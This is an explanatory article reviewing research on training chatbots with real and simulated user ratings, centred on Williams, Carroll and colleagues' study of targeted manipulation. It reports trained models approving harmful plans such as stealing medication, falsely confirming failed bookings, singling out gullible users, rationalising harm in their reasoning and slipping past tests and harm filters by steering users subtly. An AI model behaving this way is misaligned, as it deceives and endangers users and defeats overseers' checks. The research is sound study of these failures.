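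Researchers can simulate users with a language model that plays the person who asked the question, reads the chatbot's answer and rates it. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes a growing body of work that finds training with simulated users promising. Researchers can also choose how many simulated users reward bad answers, which is impossible with real people. But simulated users rate answers according to their prompts, so the results depend on how well those prompts match real users.

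### One round of training on simulated thumbs

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues ran the experiments in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which they posted in 2024 and published in 2025. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 128,000 starting prompts for four settings:

| Setting | Starting prompts | What the user wants | What earns a high rating |
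|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 | Approval of a harmful habit or plan, such as gambling or theft | Approval |
| Bookings | 12,800 | A ticket, table or room, but the booking tool always fails | Not hearing about the failure |
| Advice on risky actions | 25,600 | Help deciding whether to do something risky | Taking the risk and enjoying it |
| Politics | 12,800 | The chatbot's opinion on a political question | Agreement |

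At the start of each round, the current version of the chatbot answers 160 new starting prompts for each environment (the researchers' word for one type of conversation). The first version is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In the booking and advice conversations, another model then writes the user's next message, and the chatbot answers again.

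A rating model, usually another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scores each answer from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. The program averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

The program then ranks the conversations by score and labels the top sixteenth thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down. In a batch of 160, that would be 10 of each. The other 140 get no rating, like most answers in a real log, and the program drops them. Williams and colleagues chose this indirect method because the rating models were very bad at giving thumbs only occasionally when asked to.

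Finally, the model trains for one pass on the selected answers with KTO, and the updated model starts the next round. The learning rate is 0.00002 in the first round, four times the starting point that the KTO paper recommends, and falls by a tenth each round. Training continues until the average rating stops rising. The researchers then examine the version with the highest rating, since a company would probably release that one.

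Unlike real users, labelling by rank gives a fixed share of answers a thumbs-up and a fixed share a thumbs-down, so the threshold rises as the model changes. Once most answers flatter the user, the top sixteenth are the most flattering, and a merely polite answer may land in the bottom sixteenth. This may partly explain why the behaviour became more extreme from round to round.

### What the model learned

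Before training, the model behaved well apart from some poor advice on risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings.

In therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage whatever the user wanted to do. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling habit, was considering selling medication taken from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her she wasn't stealing. In political conversations, the model already tended to agree with users, and after training it agreed with even the most extreme views.

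In the advice setting, the model left out the drawbacks of risky choices, which made users more likely to make them. The prompts included patients wondering whether to skip their medication. Users who took the risk then reported having a good time and rated the rest of the conversation highly, so the training data never included the later harm.

The booking setting didn't require gullible users, because the user couldn't see the tool's error message. The model often claimed the booking had gone through. Sometimes it talked the user out of the trip instead, or carried on as if it had never tried to book, for example by asking for more details.

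Some of these habits carried over to other settings. A model trained only on risky advice also lied consistently about bookings.

The researchers also asked a model trained on therapy conversations to write out its reasoning before answering, and it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Their LessWrong post, *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, describes a test prompt in which thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user. The model reasoned that the doctors were wrong. A company that reads its model's reasoning to check for manipulation could therefore find only good intentions.

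### When only 2% of users reward harmful answers

Not every real user approves of harmful answers, so Williams and colleagues also trained the model on a mix of users in the therapy setting. They call users "gameable" if a harmful answer can win their approval. The other users preferred answers that were kind but set limits. Each prompt included notes about the user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent.

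When only 2% of the users were gameable, the model still learned to give them harmful answers while answering the other 98% normally. It was almost as harmful to the gameable users as when they made up a much larger share of the population.

The 98% and the 2% rate answers to different prompts, so the majority's ratings don't outweigh the minority's. The policy's probabilities depend on the prompt, which includes the notes about the user. If the notes describe somebody gullible, nearly every training rating for such a prompt rewards approval. KTO favours the majority only among users whom the model can't distinguish.

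The LessWrong post adds that the number of gameable ratings probably matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. At Meta's rate of about one heart per thousand messages, 2% of users would supply about 20 ratings per million messages if they rated as often as everyone else. A product with 100 million messages a day would collect 2,000 of these ratings daily, but a small product might never collect enough.

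The model can learn to target gameable users without a note calling them gullible. In one version of the experiment, the only clue was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the gameable users even faster. In another, the two groups wrote identical first messages, so the model could tell them apart only from their second message. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Half of the users were gameable in these extra experiments, so the results don't show whether 2% would be enough when the clues are subtle.

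In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll concludes that any information a model has about its users lets it exploit their particular weaknesses. Training on ratings from paid annotators carries less of this risk, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer. The risk is highest for chatbots that remember earlier conversations with their users.

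### Why ordinary tests missed it

The researchers gave the trained models three standard tests. The first measures how much a user's guess changes the model's answers to quiz questions. The second measures how much a user's opinion of a poem, argument or solution changes the model's feedback on it. The third measures the share of unfinished sentences for which at least one of the model's 25 completions was toxic. Lower scores are better on all three.

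| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Bookings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on risky actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

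The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the untrained one, and the model that gave dangerous advice scored slightly better. None of the tests involves a gullible person asking about a gambling habit or a failed booking, so they don't trigger the learned behaviour.

A reader of the LessWrong post asked whether the tests would work if their prompts included the notes about gameable users. The researchers guessed that the scores would be much worse. They also thought a company could afford to run such tests regularly on what its chatbot remembers about each user, but that the tests would probably miss some of the harm.

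Another language model could recognise the harmful answers in therapy talk and politics, where the trained model was open about what it was doing, but it often missed the subtler ones in the booking and advice settings. This check also requires conversations like those in training, which only the company has.

### Safety data and filtering

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing safety data into every round. They split each comparison in two public datasets, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF, into a desirable and an undesirable answer. Harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples.

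Safety data improved the test scores, as the table shows. The model trained on therapy talk with safety data looked much safer than the original Llama but still encouraged harmful behaviour. This may be partly because the pairs were split, since the better of two answers to a harmful request can still be a bad answer. But the safety data also contained few conversations like those in the simulation, so the model could learn to answer one kind of prompt safely while still giving harmful answers to another.

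They then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations selected for training and veto the harmful ones. They tried a plain instruction to look for harm, a longer set of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. A fourth version kept the vetoed answers in the data as undesirable examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the most promising versions did not add up when they were combined.

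Filtering failed in two ways. First, the judge missed much of the harm in the booking and advice settings, even though in the booking setting it could see the error messages and its instructions explained that users couldn't. Second, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage users from making them. When a user wanted a film festival pass, for example, it suggested that the subtitles might be tiring and that a trailer would be a good start. Users might never notice this steering, whereas they would eventually discover a false booking.

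The judge removed most of the harmful therapy and politics conversations, yet the model still learned to produce them. Only borderline answers remained, but the slightly more approving ones still tended to get better ratings. The researchers suspect that the model extrapolated from this trend. If so, to make a log safe, a developer has to delete its worst examples and also make sure that the ratings don't favour the more harmful of two acceptable answers.

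Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole, because the ratings still reward manipulation after each fix. Someone in the audience asked whether a company could train a model to recognise gameable users and leave out their ratings. Carroll thought it might be possible, since the trained model's reasoning sometimes identified what made a user vulnerable. But the company would first need to know which users were gameable, and in the simulation the researchers had decided that.

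### How far the results apply to real users

An obvious objection is that the simulated users rewarded harmful answers because the researchers designed them to. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the simulation are unrealistic, including a booking tool that never works. They say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to measure how often it does. They argue that the result matters if even a few real people rate answers this way, because 2% of users were enough for manipulation to emerge.

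Real users may reward bad answers for several reasons. Some want their views confirmed, and others rate an answer before its harm appears or can't see what the chatbot did. Others mean to cause harm, and *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hostile raters may be able to shift a model trained on votes.

The argument that such users exist is convincing, but the argument about how strongly their ratings would affect a real model is less convincing. The researchers chose the four settings because they expected harmful behaviour to emerge there, and nearly all the training data came from those settings. In a real log, ratings that reward harm would be scattered among millions of ratings of answers about recipes and code.

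Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested preference training with real people in *PRISM-X*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on preferences that people from many countries had given two years earlier. Then 530 of the same people talked to the trained and untrained models without knowing which was which. These participants rated the trained model 4.3 points higher than the untrained one on a 100-point scale, and a version that also adapted to each person 5.8 points higher.

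A judging model scored the trained models 0.5 points higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale. Each additional point of sycophancy went with a rating about 2.3 points higher, after a correction for length. By this estimate, only about one point of the trained models' advantage came from sycophancy, and about two came from their more specific answers. Real people do reward sycophancy, but the sycophancy in this study was much milder than encouraging a user to steal medication.

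Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users rewarded sycophancy about as much as the real ones, and their overall ranking of the models was very similar. They were much worse at predicting individual preferences. GPT-4o picked a participant's favourite 40% of the time when shown the same four conversations and 32% of the time when it held its own, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time.

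Simulations therefore seem to predict what users reward on average more reliably than how users differ. The 2% result depends on those differences. It shows what the training method does when a minority of users is gameable, but the simulation can't show how large that minority is among real users or whether their messages reveal their weaknesses.

The starting model is another weakness. Williams and colleagues repeated the training on Google's Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour rose significantly there too, although they tuned the settings less. But all of these models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. Newer models may have safety training that is harder to undo, but they may also be better at telling users apart.

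The researchers expect the same problem with any optimiser, because the fault lies in the feedback. They got similar results from supervised fine-tuning on only the best-rated conversations, though training was slower and less reliable. Meta's goodbyes, which came from a reward model and not from KTO, also fit this explanation. The researchers are right about the incentive, since any method that raises ratings will favour whatever gets high ratings. But how far a model moves in that direction still depends on the method, how closely training ties the policy to the reference model, and when the developer stops.

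### A small model that learns every night

Ratings can also make a model worse at its job without teaching it to manipulate anyone. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied small models that work during the day and train at night on the attempts that seemed to go well. Most of the 127 runs used a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which attempted 30 purchases a day for simulated users in an online store. A judge decided which attempts it should learn from. Training used supervised fine-tuning on the accepted attempts, plus DPO in some conditions, but not KTO.

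The score, from 0 to 100, is the average quality of the model's purchases on 50 test tasks. It started at about 13. When the judge knew the true outcome, the score reached 62 within a week and stayed there. One such run was still at 61 after a year.

When the model judged its own attempts, its score rose to 55 by day 7 and fell to 27 by day 14. It did no better when it could also read the user's reaction. In five year-long runs of that kind, the score peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended the year at 5.

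Kongsilp then gave the scoring to a separate small model that read the user's reaction and stayed fixed during each run. This worked fairly well when users reacted plainly. When they reacted more like real people, three of five runs collapsed to between 0 and 3 after the first night. In each, the judge had scored a polite goodbye as approval. One user who had received nothing thanked the model warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave the attempt the top score.

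A new version of the judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result and ignored it if it wasn't. On recorded reactions, this cut the share of polite complaints and goodbyes that the judge classified as success from 15.8% to 1.0%. Four of five runs then scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached with the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite goodbye on the first night.

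The four good runs also declined, to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although failed attempts made up at most 10% of their training examples. They had only about two examples a day, compared with 20 for the runs that used the true outcome. Having so few examples may have caused the decline, but Kongsilp didn't test a run with two correct examples a day.

The share of failed attempts in the training data was the best predictor of how a run ended. Across 97 two-week runs, its rank correlation with the final score was −0.81. Part of this correlation is circular, because a collapsed model produces mostly failures to train on. The first night is better evidence, since every run started from about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a separate judge, seven trained on a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended with a score of 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and that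 run never trained on any attempts.

These sharp collapses may be specific to the task. The model learned little more than to complete a purchase instead of browsing until it ran out of steps, and a few bad examples could undo that. The comparison with the true outcome is also not quite fair, because the model retried failed tasks and trained on the resulting pairs only in the runs with the other judges.

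The last experiment moved to customer service, where the simulated customers couldn't see whether the model had changed their booking or order. Kongsilp hadn't designed these customers or prompted them to be gullible. They often thanked the model sincerely after it had failed, and 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted were failures. The 1.7-billion-parameter model completed 23% of the test tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days.

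Even training on the true outcome lowered that model's score, from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of its successful conversations were about airline bookings, where it was already strongest, and it got worse at phone support, which was not in its training. There were only three runs of each kind and none without training, so the size of these drops is uncertain.

A better judge can't fix the customers' mistake, because their thanks were genuine. The developer of a booking assistant could instead record whether each booking went through and leave out any thumbs-up that the record contradicts. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, this would catch the false confirmations, but not the case where the chatbot talked a user out of going.
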